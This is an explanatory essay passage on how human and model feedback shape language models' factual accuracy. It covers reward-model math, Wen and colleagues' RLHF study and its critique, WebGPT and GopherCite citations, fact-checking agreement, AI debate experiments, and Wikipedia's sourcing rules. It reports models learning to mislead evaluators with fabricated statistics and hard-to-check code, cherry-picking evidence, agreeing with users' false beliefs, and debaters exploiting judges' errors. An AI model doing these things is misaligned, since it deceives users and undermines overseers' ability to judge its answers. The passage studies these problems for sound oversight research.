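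P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If people prefer A a fraction p of the time, and the reward model fits that perfectly, the difference is:

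r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 60% of comparisons. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if 60% of annotators firmly believed the wrong answer, or if most of them were guessing and leaned slightly toward the one that sounded better.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyze, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β(r_A − r_B)), where β measures how strongly the training favors high rewards. If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, then with β at 1 it writes the wrong one 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and it writes the wrong answer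 88% of the time.

Bad labels do the most damage on questions where the model's answers are closely split between right and wrong. If the model already gave the correct answer 99 times out of 100, the same push would raise the wrong answer's share from 1% to only about 7%.

The calculation is the same if the correct answer wins 60% of comparisons, so annotators who are right only slightly more often than wrong can still make a model much more accurate. Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones. A correct answer that wins 90% of the time has a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, which is more than five times the 0.41 lead from winning 60%. On a given question, a few comparisons where the error is obvious can outweigh a larger number where annotators slightly prefer the wrong answer.

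Shapira and colleagues also tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's stated false belief or to answers that correct it. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers did on the rest. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the false belief became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second, as the theory predicts.

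### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the whole process in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from several people who had read the passage without a time limit. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built for this task, and another with a general reward model based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users.

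For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, about 34 on average. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set, without using a model of human ratings. They chose two easy tests because they had noticed that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

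In all three cases approval rose while correctness barely improved, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

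The evaluators worked just as hard after the models were trained. They were paid more for correct decisions, used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model had become better at making up convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the students wrote.

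Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows about ordinary RLHF. After examining the code, they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training setup for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway, better arguments were almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

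They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing text as realistic, since people judging a model often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the human judges in the earlier work behind this design had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct. Chandna's team tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the problem, where about a third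 of the task descriptions were cut short.

The criticism doesn't invalidate the human results. The evaluators did have the passages and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, so a persuasive wrong argument can convince a careful reader who has three minutes. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward model has no access to the facts, but it doesn't establish that normal RLHF will produce such arguments. It is still relevant to the lisinopril question if neither the annotators nor the reward model has access to the correct dose.

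### Where non-experts judge well

Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion from evidence of biased ratings. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which indicates whether an answer is true, and that RLHF therefore creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient." If so, making an answer more accurate would not raise its reward. Under the formula, a correct answer would win exactly half its comparisons with equally polished wrong ones.

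The experiments don't support such a general claim. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the factual errors that people noticed slightly lowered an answer's score. In the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' reading task, a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences helped raise accuracy by 23 points. The gain may not come entirely from those users' ratings, because a reward model starts out as a language model and can already process the passage. But such a large gain would be hard to explain if the ratings had taught it only to reward style.

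Non-experts also do several rating tasks well. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different question, and annotators rated them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Annotators agreed closely about whether a model had refused a request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less about whether it had made a factual error (0.64). Under every style instruction, the share of answers they marked as irrelevant was within about four percentage points of the researchers' share.

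Non-expert raters do better when they can test an answer directly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, before the model was trained with RLHF, students judged about 69% of programs correctly, while people judging answers about a reading passage were right only 57% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The students knew Python, so they weren't complete novices, but they could also run a program and see what happened, which a rater can't do with an answer about a drug dose.

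The medical study gives a rough idea of how much information ratings carry when raters can't test the answers. Suppose a lay annotator compares an accurate answer with a less accurate one, and judges each valid at the rates Shekar and colleagues found, 95% and 87%. If the annotator picks whichever answer seems valid, and guesses when both or neither do, they will choose the accurate one about 54% of the time. This assumes that they judge the two answers independently and that the difference between the rates isn't just chance. The reward-model formula would then score the accurate answer about 0.16 higher, and a preference for longer or more confident answers could easily cancel that out.

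## Giving annotators quoted sources or opposing arguments

An annotator who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to answer an easier question about it without learning the subject. A developer can show the annotator a passage and ask whether it supports the claim. The developer can also have two models argue for opposite answers and ask the annotator which made the better case.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

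In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser. The model could copy extracts from the pages it visited and wrote answers that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, with each answer accompanied by its own extracts.

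OpenAI did not require these annotators to research whether an answer was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be "difficult and subjective". The full procedure was:

1. Rate how trustworthy each answer's sources are.
2. Mark how well each claim is supported, either by a reliable source or as common knowledge, and whether it is relevant to the question.
3. Compare the two answers on points such as coherence and how much unsupported information they contain.
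4. Choose the more useful answer overall, giving most weight to whether it contains unsupported information.

Only the final choice went into training. For most of the project, it was also the only rating OpenAI required in 90% of tasks, so many annotators may not have marked each claim.

Nakano and colleagues expected sources to make annotators agree more. Their annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI later reported the same figure for InstructGPT, whose annotators mostly had no sources, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Annotators who agree about which claims have support can also disagree about which answer is more useful.

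For GopherCite, DeepMind asked annotators about support more directly. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had their model attach a quotation to each answer, and the software ensured that the quotation matched the source word for word. Annotators first decided whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and then whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and annotators who happened to know that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported. Finally, they chose the answer they preferred.

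GopherCite's reward model had some evidence to use, unlike the one in Wen and colleagues' reading task, because it received the same quotation as the annotators, though not the rest of the page. Annotators found 80% of the best model's answers both plausible and supported on a set of short factual questions, and 67% on questions from Reddit. Those figures rose to about 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward, so the reward model had evidently learned something useful from annotators' judgments of support.

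### A claim that is supported but false

Suppose a model answers that adults start lisinopril at 40 milligrams once a day, and quotes a careless health website: "Adults with high blood pressure start on 40 milligrams of lisinopril once a day." Because the quotation matches the claim's drug, patients, dose and frequency, an annotator following GopherCite's instructions should mark the answer as supported. The rule about answers annotators know to be false doesn't apply, because this annotator doesn't know the answer is false.

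An annotator following WebGPT's full procedure has another chance to catch the error by giving the website a low trustworthiness rating. The label then depends on how well the annotator judges health websites and on OpenAI's instructions for judging them. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that they had made difficult decisions about which sources to trust and did not expect everyone to agree.

An accurate quotation from a reliable source can still mislead. For example, a hospital's page might give the correct starting dose of a drug, but also have a section for patients who have taken it for months that says "The usual dose is 40 milligrams once a day." If a model quotes only that sentence to a new patient, the answer is wrong for that patient. An annotator who sees only the quotation can't tell that it came from the wrong section.

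Menick and colleagues had people rate GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions, in two ways. Raters who saw the answers with their supporting quotations judged 59.3% of them plausible and supported. Raters who instead saw the answers with lists of correct and incorrect answers judged only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore rated plausible and supported but not truthful. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary questions.

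When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation matched the claim, but the raters' comments suggest they knew that answers like this weren't literally true.

A model that gives the correct answer has nothing to quote, because few people would bother to publish a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow. Menick and colleagues give another example, that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would take quoted evidence about the occupation of every president. If a developer rewards only supported answers, training will favor a false answer with a quotation over a true answer without one.

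WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the TruthfulQA questions. Nakano and colleagues attributed this partly to its tendency to use reliable sources, which came from both the search engine's filtering and the instructions to annotators. GopherCite passed along documents from any source, but the two teams' tests weren't identical, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of rating sources. WebGPT could also rely on bad pages, and one of its answers was that people can "make a wish come true by the power of thought".

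Both teams also worried about cherry-picking. The model chooses which evidence the annotator sees, so training rewards it for choosing evidence that annotators find convincing. A single drug trial may look decisive to someone who doesn't know that several later trials failed to replicate it. Citations can also make a wrong answer look authoritative, and so more persuasive to users.

### How reliably people judge support

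People who read the same evidence can still disagree about whether it supports a claim. Two October 2026 studies on automatic fact-checking give figures on this disagreement.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested five methods of training models to be more accurate and found almost no significant improvement over the original model. They scored long answers with an automatic checker that splits each answer into claims and checks each claim against web search results. To test the checker, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. For each claim, they had the original question, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and had to ignore anything they already knew.

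The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims if "cannot tell" counts as unsupported. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They worked from detailed written rules and probably took more care than a typical paid annotator.

Where the researchers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The checker had missed support for about a third of the claims it rejected. A developer that treats "unsupported" as "false" would therefore penalize a model for many well-supported claims.

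The choice of sources matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, only about two-fifths of the previously supported claims still had support, even though the claims were just as true.

A well-supported claim also isn't necessarily useful. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. Its answer scored 0.93 for factuality, close to the maximum, because the general statements were well supported.

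Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, decided for annotators which sources were acceptable. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, with medicine and health as the largest subject. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages. The pages could come only from 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, news organizations, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. Each label therefore depends on the institutions that vetted the sources and on the researchers who chose those institutions.

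Annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded the deciding passage for the first two. If one annotator found support and the other two answered "not enough information", the final label was "supported". This rule works much like a skip button, because people who found nothing don't outvote someone who did. But it also lets one person's misreading decide the label. Even with this rule, 29% of the claims ended up as "not enough information", although almost all of them had pages to check.

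Two more people then relabeled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. These people had the deciding passage in front of them, whereas Amatya's team had to look through up to ten search results. The studies used different claims and languages, but the gap between their results suggests that finding the right passage is harder than reading it. The six AI models that Niwa and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. With only the claim and the deciding passage, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When they had to find the evidence among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71.

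Niwa and colleagues also had a rule for claims that something did not happen. An annotator marked such a claim as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. This lets annotators label claims when there is nothing to quote, but it makes the label depend on how good the search was. If the search missed an announcement, the annotator would approve a false claim that there had been none.

People make mistakes even when judging a single passage. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared trained human judges with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Each judged whether a passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence that cited it. The human judges chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when working from scratch, and 72% of the time when they could see its label. The two groups of judgments covered different topics,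 so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase.

Another person reviewed 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o on about half of them and with the original human judge on about a third. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others marked a sentence as supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, and the researchers suspected that these judges had relied on memory. Showing judges an AI label could correct the first kind of mistake, but judges may accept the label without checking it.

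### Adding an opponent

Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggested countering cherry-picking with debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. In a typical version, two copies of a model receive opposite answers to a question and argue for them over several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do then chooses the better-defended answer. A developer can train the debaters to win, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

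In the lisinopril example, the model defending 40 milligrams might quote the careless website. Its opponent could quote the drug's official prescribing information and point out that the website names no source. An annotator who knows no pharmacology can still see that the opponent answered the first model's evidence and received no good reply.

This is close to what Goldman called indirect argumentative justification, which means inferring which side knows more from how a dispute goes. Debate between copies of one model has an advantage over his example of two human experts, where one may win just by being a better speaker. The copies are equally skilled, so if one answer keeps winning, the reason is probably something about the answer. It could be winning because it is true, but also because it sounds more plausible or fits what the judge already believes.

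Researchers usually compare debate with one or both of two baselines. In one, the judge answers without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where an annotator often reads a model's case for its own answer and nobody argues against it.

The early successes came from questions about a text the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human and AI debaters and found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. They also found evidence that judges were more accurate when the humans debating were more skilled, but less accurate when a lone human adviser was more skilled. If the same holds for AI, then as models get better at arguing, debate will become more reliable and ordinary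 feedback will become less reliable.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about such texts. They ran each debate in both orders, so a judge who always favored the first speaker would gain nothing. Human judges without access to the text reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

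Debate looks especially useful when the debaters can quote a text the judge can't see, because almost anything they quote is new to the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied weak models judging stronger ones, and also tried questions without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues report that on those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also cite a 2026 result that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters would probably have that advantage on the lisinopril question.

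### Judges with opinions of their own

Unlike the people in the hidden-text experiments, who had little reason to favor either answer in advance, annotators often do, especially on political or medical subjects. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and had them judge claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o, both with relevant sources to cite, argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false", and the judge could question them. In the consultancy condition, the judge dealt with only one copy. Each session took about 11 minutes.

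Carro and colleagues tested subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers relied on Claude Opus 4.5 knowing more than the judges, rather than giving the debaters a text hidden from the judges. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each judge read only one debate.

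The table gives the percentage of human judges' answers that were correct, before and after each procedure:

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

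Debate helped in every group. Among the skeptics, though, its advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

Rahman's data also show why relying on a single adviser is risky. Judges switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions where the adviser contradicted their wrong one, but they also switched to the wrong answer in 51% of sessions where the adviser contradicted their right one.

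The gain in Carro's experiment is harder to interpret because judges started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If a debate merely made people doubt their first answer and guess, accuracy would rise to 50%, accounting for about half of the 16-point improvement. The group with a single adviser started near 50%, so it had no room to improve this way. Rahman's judges started well above 50%, so their seven-point gain is better evidence that debate helps people recognize the right answer.

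The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were correct. Carro and colleagues pooled two groups who had read debates about the questions they were answering, and found that 61% of their judgments were correct. Of the roughly 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. A developer could use only the confident judgments as labels, but it would then discard most of the judgments it had paid for.

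In the idealized reward model described earlier, raising judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% would widen the gap between the right answer's reward and the wrong answer's from ln(0.632/0.368), or about 0.54, to about 0.85. This assumes that judges are equally accurate on every question. An average of 70% could include some questions that most judges get wrong, and on those, training would still push the model toward the wrong answer.

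The benefit of debate doesn't reliably extend to AI judges. In Carro's experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their work doesn't show whether debate helps people with strong views on that subject.

Some researchers now use debate to produce training rewards directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's position or argument before assigning a reward. Carro and colleagues describe two other 2026 experiments. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training on AI feedback. In the other, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical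 reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Questions that experts still dispute

The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but Rahman and colleagues took the correct answers from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. Carro's questions also had established answers. Researchers need such answers to measure whether judges get more accurate, so these experiments provide little evidence about questions that experts haven't settled.

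The experiments cover questions like the lisinopril one, where specialists agree on the starting dose but the annotator doesn't know it. The debater with the correct answer can cite better sources, and a careful layperson has a fair chance of noticing.

It would be different if specialists disagreed about whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks for patients over 80. Both debaters could cite real trials and answer each other's objections. Goldman's inference depends on one side responding visibly better than the other, which might not happen. If one side did look stronger, that might be because the drug's manufacturer had paid for more studies, an imbalance that equally skilled debaters wouldn't correct.

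A judge who has to choose a side on an open question would produce a label that looks the same as one for a settled question. Menick and colleagues warned about models that present one view as fact where no consensus exists, and thought an opposing model might help by pointing out that the claim is contentious. For that to affect training, the judge would need the option to answer that experts disagree, and the developer would have to reward models for saying so.

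Researchers could test debate on questions that experts once disputed but have since resolved, giving the debaters only the evidence available before the resolution. This would resemble Goldman's eclipse example. The resolution would have to come after the debaters' training data ends, because otherwise they might already know which side was right.

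## How Wikipedia decides what may be stated

Some of the labels in the fact-checking studies depended on Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues' approved websites included some that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly, and Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article. Anyone can volunteer to write these articles without proving a qualification, so someone editing the article on lisinopril may know no more pharmacology than the annotator in the earlier example. The editors have therefore had to develop rules for deciding what an article says when they can't assume that anyone in the discussion knows the answer.

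### The rules for a single statement

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it read in April 2024, editors may add only information that a reliable source has already published, "even if you are sure something is true." A cardiologist who has prescribed lisinopril for twenty years can't add the starting dose on her own word, because readers can't check who she is or whether she remembers correctly. Any editor, with or without medical training, can add it by citing a textbook.

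Whoever adds or restores a statement is responsible for finding a source for it. Editors must cite a source for quotations and for anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. If nobody supplies one, any editor may delete the statement. Once someone has cited a source in good faith, an editor who wants to remove the statement must name a specific problem, such as that the source is unreliable or doesn't support the claim. Wikipedia's editors can leave a statement out until someone finds a source for it, whereas an annotator comparing two answers has to pick one.

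The source must support the statement directly, meaning the information appears in it explicitly. GopherCite's annotators made much the same check, but Wikipedia's editors can read the whole source and see whether a quotation is missing its context.

Editors also may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion, which Wikipedia calls original research. Suppose an editor reads in one textbook that patients with kidney disease need lower doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, and in another that lisinopril is such a drug. The editor may report both facts but may not conclude that these patients need less lisinopril unless a source draws that conclusion. The conclusion would be correct here, but a novice often can't tell a sound inference of this kind from an unsound one. The rule therefore keeps out some true statements so that editors don't have to judge the reasoning.

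When reliable sources disagree, for example about a drug, editors describe the significant views in rough proportion to their prominence in those sources, a principle Wikipedia calls due weight. They name who holds each view and can leave out views that only a tiny minority holds. Judging how prominent a view is takes more knowledge than checking a citation, especially because websites copy one another, which can make a view seem more widely held than it is.

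Wikipedia requires multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims. A claim may be exceptional if it is surprising and few mainstream sources have covered it, or if it contradicts the prevailing view among specialists. An editor has to know roughly what that view is to notice the contradiction. The rule also delays the inclusion of correct but surprising discoveries until other sources cover them.

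The rules are strictest in medicine. According to Wiki Education's *When do these MEDRS guidelines apply?*, part of a training course for new editors, the medical sourcing rules cover any statement that someone could conceivably use to draw conclusions about their own health, even in an article about something else. A drug dose would qualify. The same course's *poor medical sources* tells editors to avoid newspaper stories, blogs and nearly all papers in medical journals, other than reviews that examine many studies. An editor who followed this advice would not cite an individual drug trial, however promising, so the article would be less affected if later trials failed to replicate it.

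Under these rules, the careless health website from the earlier example would probably not count as a source. Editors made a similar decision about Healthline, a popular medical site, in 2023. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, they found that non-expert freelancers wrote much of its content and that the information was often wrong, sometimes dangerously.

Editors may leave a fact out of an article even when it has a good source. Wikipedia's style guide for medical articles advises them to leave out doses unless the article needs them, because an encyclopedia isn't an instruction manual. Wikipedia therefore usually doesn't answer the lisinopril question.

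### What "verifiability, not truth" meant

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to state that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth." According to *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, this meant that a statement needed a reliable source to be included but could still be rejected for other reasons, such as undue weight. The phrase was also meant to stop editors from deleting well-sourced views merely because they disagreed with them.

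To many people, the phrase "verifiability, not truth" sounded as if Wikipedia didn't mind being wrong. In Wikipedia's verifiability RfC (2011), a formal discussion about revising the wording, one editor called the phrase "the single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia" and complained that it made published falsehoods acceptable. Another hoped that a revision would end a lot of pointless legalistic arguing. By April 2024 the phrase appeared only in a footnote, and the main text had a milder sentence about being sure that something is true, but the requirement was the same.

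The essay recommends a stricter standard of "verifiability and truth," under which editors would also check what a source cites and compare the source with opposing ones. A novice can do part of this, such as noticing that a health website cites nothing. But an editor who suspects that a drug's official prescribing information is wrong is in the same position the novice was in originally.

Tkacz (2012) argued in *The Truth of Wikipedia* that Wikipedia did not escape questions of truth by adopting a neutral point of view. The way editors choose sources supports him, because they call a source reliable largely when they expect what it publishes to be true.

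### How editors rate sources

Editors look for publications with a reputation for checking facts, and they usually decide on the article's discussion page whether a source is good enough. If they can't agree, they can take the question to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum with searchable archives. For a more formal decision, someone opens a request for comment (RfC). Editors argue for one of several ratings, and one editor then summarizes the consensus in a closing statement. Normally only a newer RfC can overturn that consensus.

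Since 2018 editors have collected the results in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which covers sources that come up repeatedly. It has five main categories:

| Category | What editors may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it on subjects within its expertise | Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal |
| No consensus | Judge each use separately | National Review, Salon |
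| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in rare cases, such as for its own views | The Epoch Times, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | Nothing, unless someone approves the specific link | Breitbart News, Natural News |

Many ratings apply only to certain subjects or periods. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over. They reached no consensus about the next two years, and rate it as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

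Early in 2026, editors also deprecated Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok models. Editors can't cite Wikipedia's own articles as sources, and Grokipedia adapted many of its first articles from Wikipedia, so citing it could amount to Wikipedia citing itself. It would be similarly circular for an annotator to check ChatGPT's answer by asking ChatGPT.

Deprecation restricts a source less than people tend to think. When an established editor tries to cite a deprecated source, the software typically shows a warning, which the editor can dismiss. A bot usually reverts such links if they come from unregistered users or accounts less than a week old. Blacklisting, by contrast, prevents an editor from saving the link, and administrators mostly use it against spam. A source can be both deprecated and blacklisted, as Healthline is.

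The amount of discussion behind a rating varies widely. A source can enter the list after two significant discussions, and a noticeboard discussion can count as significant with only two participants. So a handful of people may have decided the rating of an obscure source, while more than a hundred argued over Fox News. Editors mark an entry as stale if nobody has discussed the source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, but they generally keep following the old rating.

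### The Daily Mail, Fox News and the Anti-Defamation League

In February 2017 the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, became the first source that editors formally deprecated. The closing summary of the discussion cited the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication." Opponents argued that it was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. Editors may still use its old articles in a historical context. They upheld the decision in another request for comment in 2019.

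The Times of London suspected that Wikipedia's editors disliked the Daily Mail's opinions more than its errors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that the paper ran "stories that simply aren't true." Examples of false stories can't fully settle the question, because every newspaper prints some. Comparing error rates in random samples of articles from the Mail and its rivals would provide stronger evidence.

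In 2010 Wikipedia's editors decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. On Wikipedia, a biased outlet can be a good source if it gets its facts right. In July 2020 the editors withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for science and politics, citing Fox's coverage of COVID-19 and climate change and its false reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. Some participants in the debate argued that a steady number of errors and retractions is normal for a reliable news organization.

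In a further RfC in 2022, editors rated Fox marginally reliable on those subjects and barred its use for exceptional claims. On Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (2022), one editor who wanted a lower rating wrote that Fox had contradicted known facts too often "to push a particular agenda (or several)." By June 2024, editors rated Fox generally unreliable for politics and science, but this did not affect its other reporting or the local stations it owns. The rating changed several times over fourteen years, and each time editors could read the arguments behind the previous decision.

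The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks hate groups. In May 2024 its entry described it as generally reliable, while noting that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. After a two-month discussion with 120 participants, editors replaced that entry with three, which Wikipedia's list of perennial sources still had in June 2025:

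- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism, the ADL is generally unreliable.
- On other antisemitism, editors can roughly take it as reliable but should judge case by case.
- On everything else, including American extremism, it is generally reliable.

The closing administrator cited evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and published false statements about the conflict without retracting them. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, replied that it doesn't intervene in how editors classify sources. In Slate, Stephen Harrison pointed out that headlines reporting a complete ban were wrong, though he thought editors could better explain why they treat advocacy groups differently depending on the context.

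Part of this dispute was about definitions. Editors objected that the ADL used a definition of antisemitism that its critics consider too broad, and that it counted some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. Fact-checking can't settle whether a chant was antisemitic when both sides agree on what was chanted. Editors who rate the source lower because of its definition are taking a side in that disagreement. A false statement that the source never retracted is a much better reason to distrust it.

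### The charge of political bias

The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, made a broader complaint in 2025, calling the list a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. On the group's website, Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, accused Wales of playing it down. Breitbart is on Wikipedia's spam blacklist, as is the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that editors believe planned to expose their identities. Most of the others are not literally blacklisted, but the distinction may not matter much to an outlet that wants to appear in Wikipedia. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, found that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds.

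Editors have also deprecated left-wing outlets, including The Grayzone and Occupy Democrats, and they rate The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph, whose opinion pages are conservative, as generally reliable. So the ratings don't simply reflect editors' politics, but editors could still hold conservative outlets to a stricter standard. To test for that, a researcher would have to compare the ratings of outlets with different politics but similar error rates.

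Critics also object to who makes the decisions. The debates are public, but most participants use pseudonyms, and readers can't check their qualifications. The journalist Ashley Rindsberg called the list the creation of "a single influential editor." That claim is hard to reconcile with the ADL decision, though it could be closer to the truth for entries that few people have discussed.

In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger describes himself as responsible for the site's original neutrality policy and parts of its verifiability policy. He wants Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. Wikipedia blocked him in June 2026 after his campaign for changes, News Radio 690 KTSM reported in *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). By then, the House Oversight Committee was among those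 investigating alleged bias and manipulation on the site.

### How accurate and how neutral the articles are

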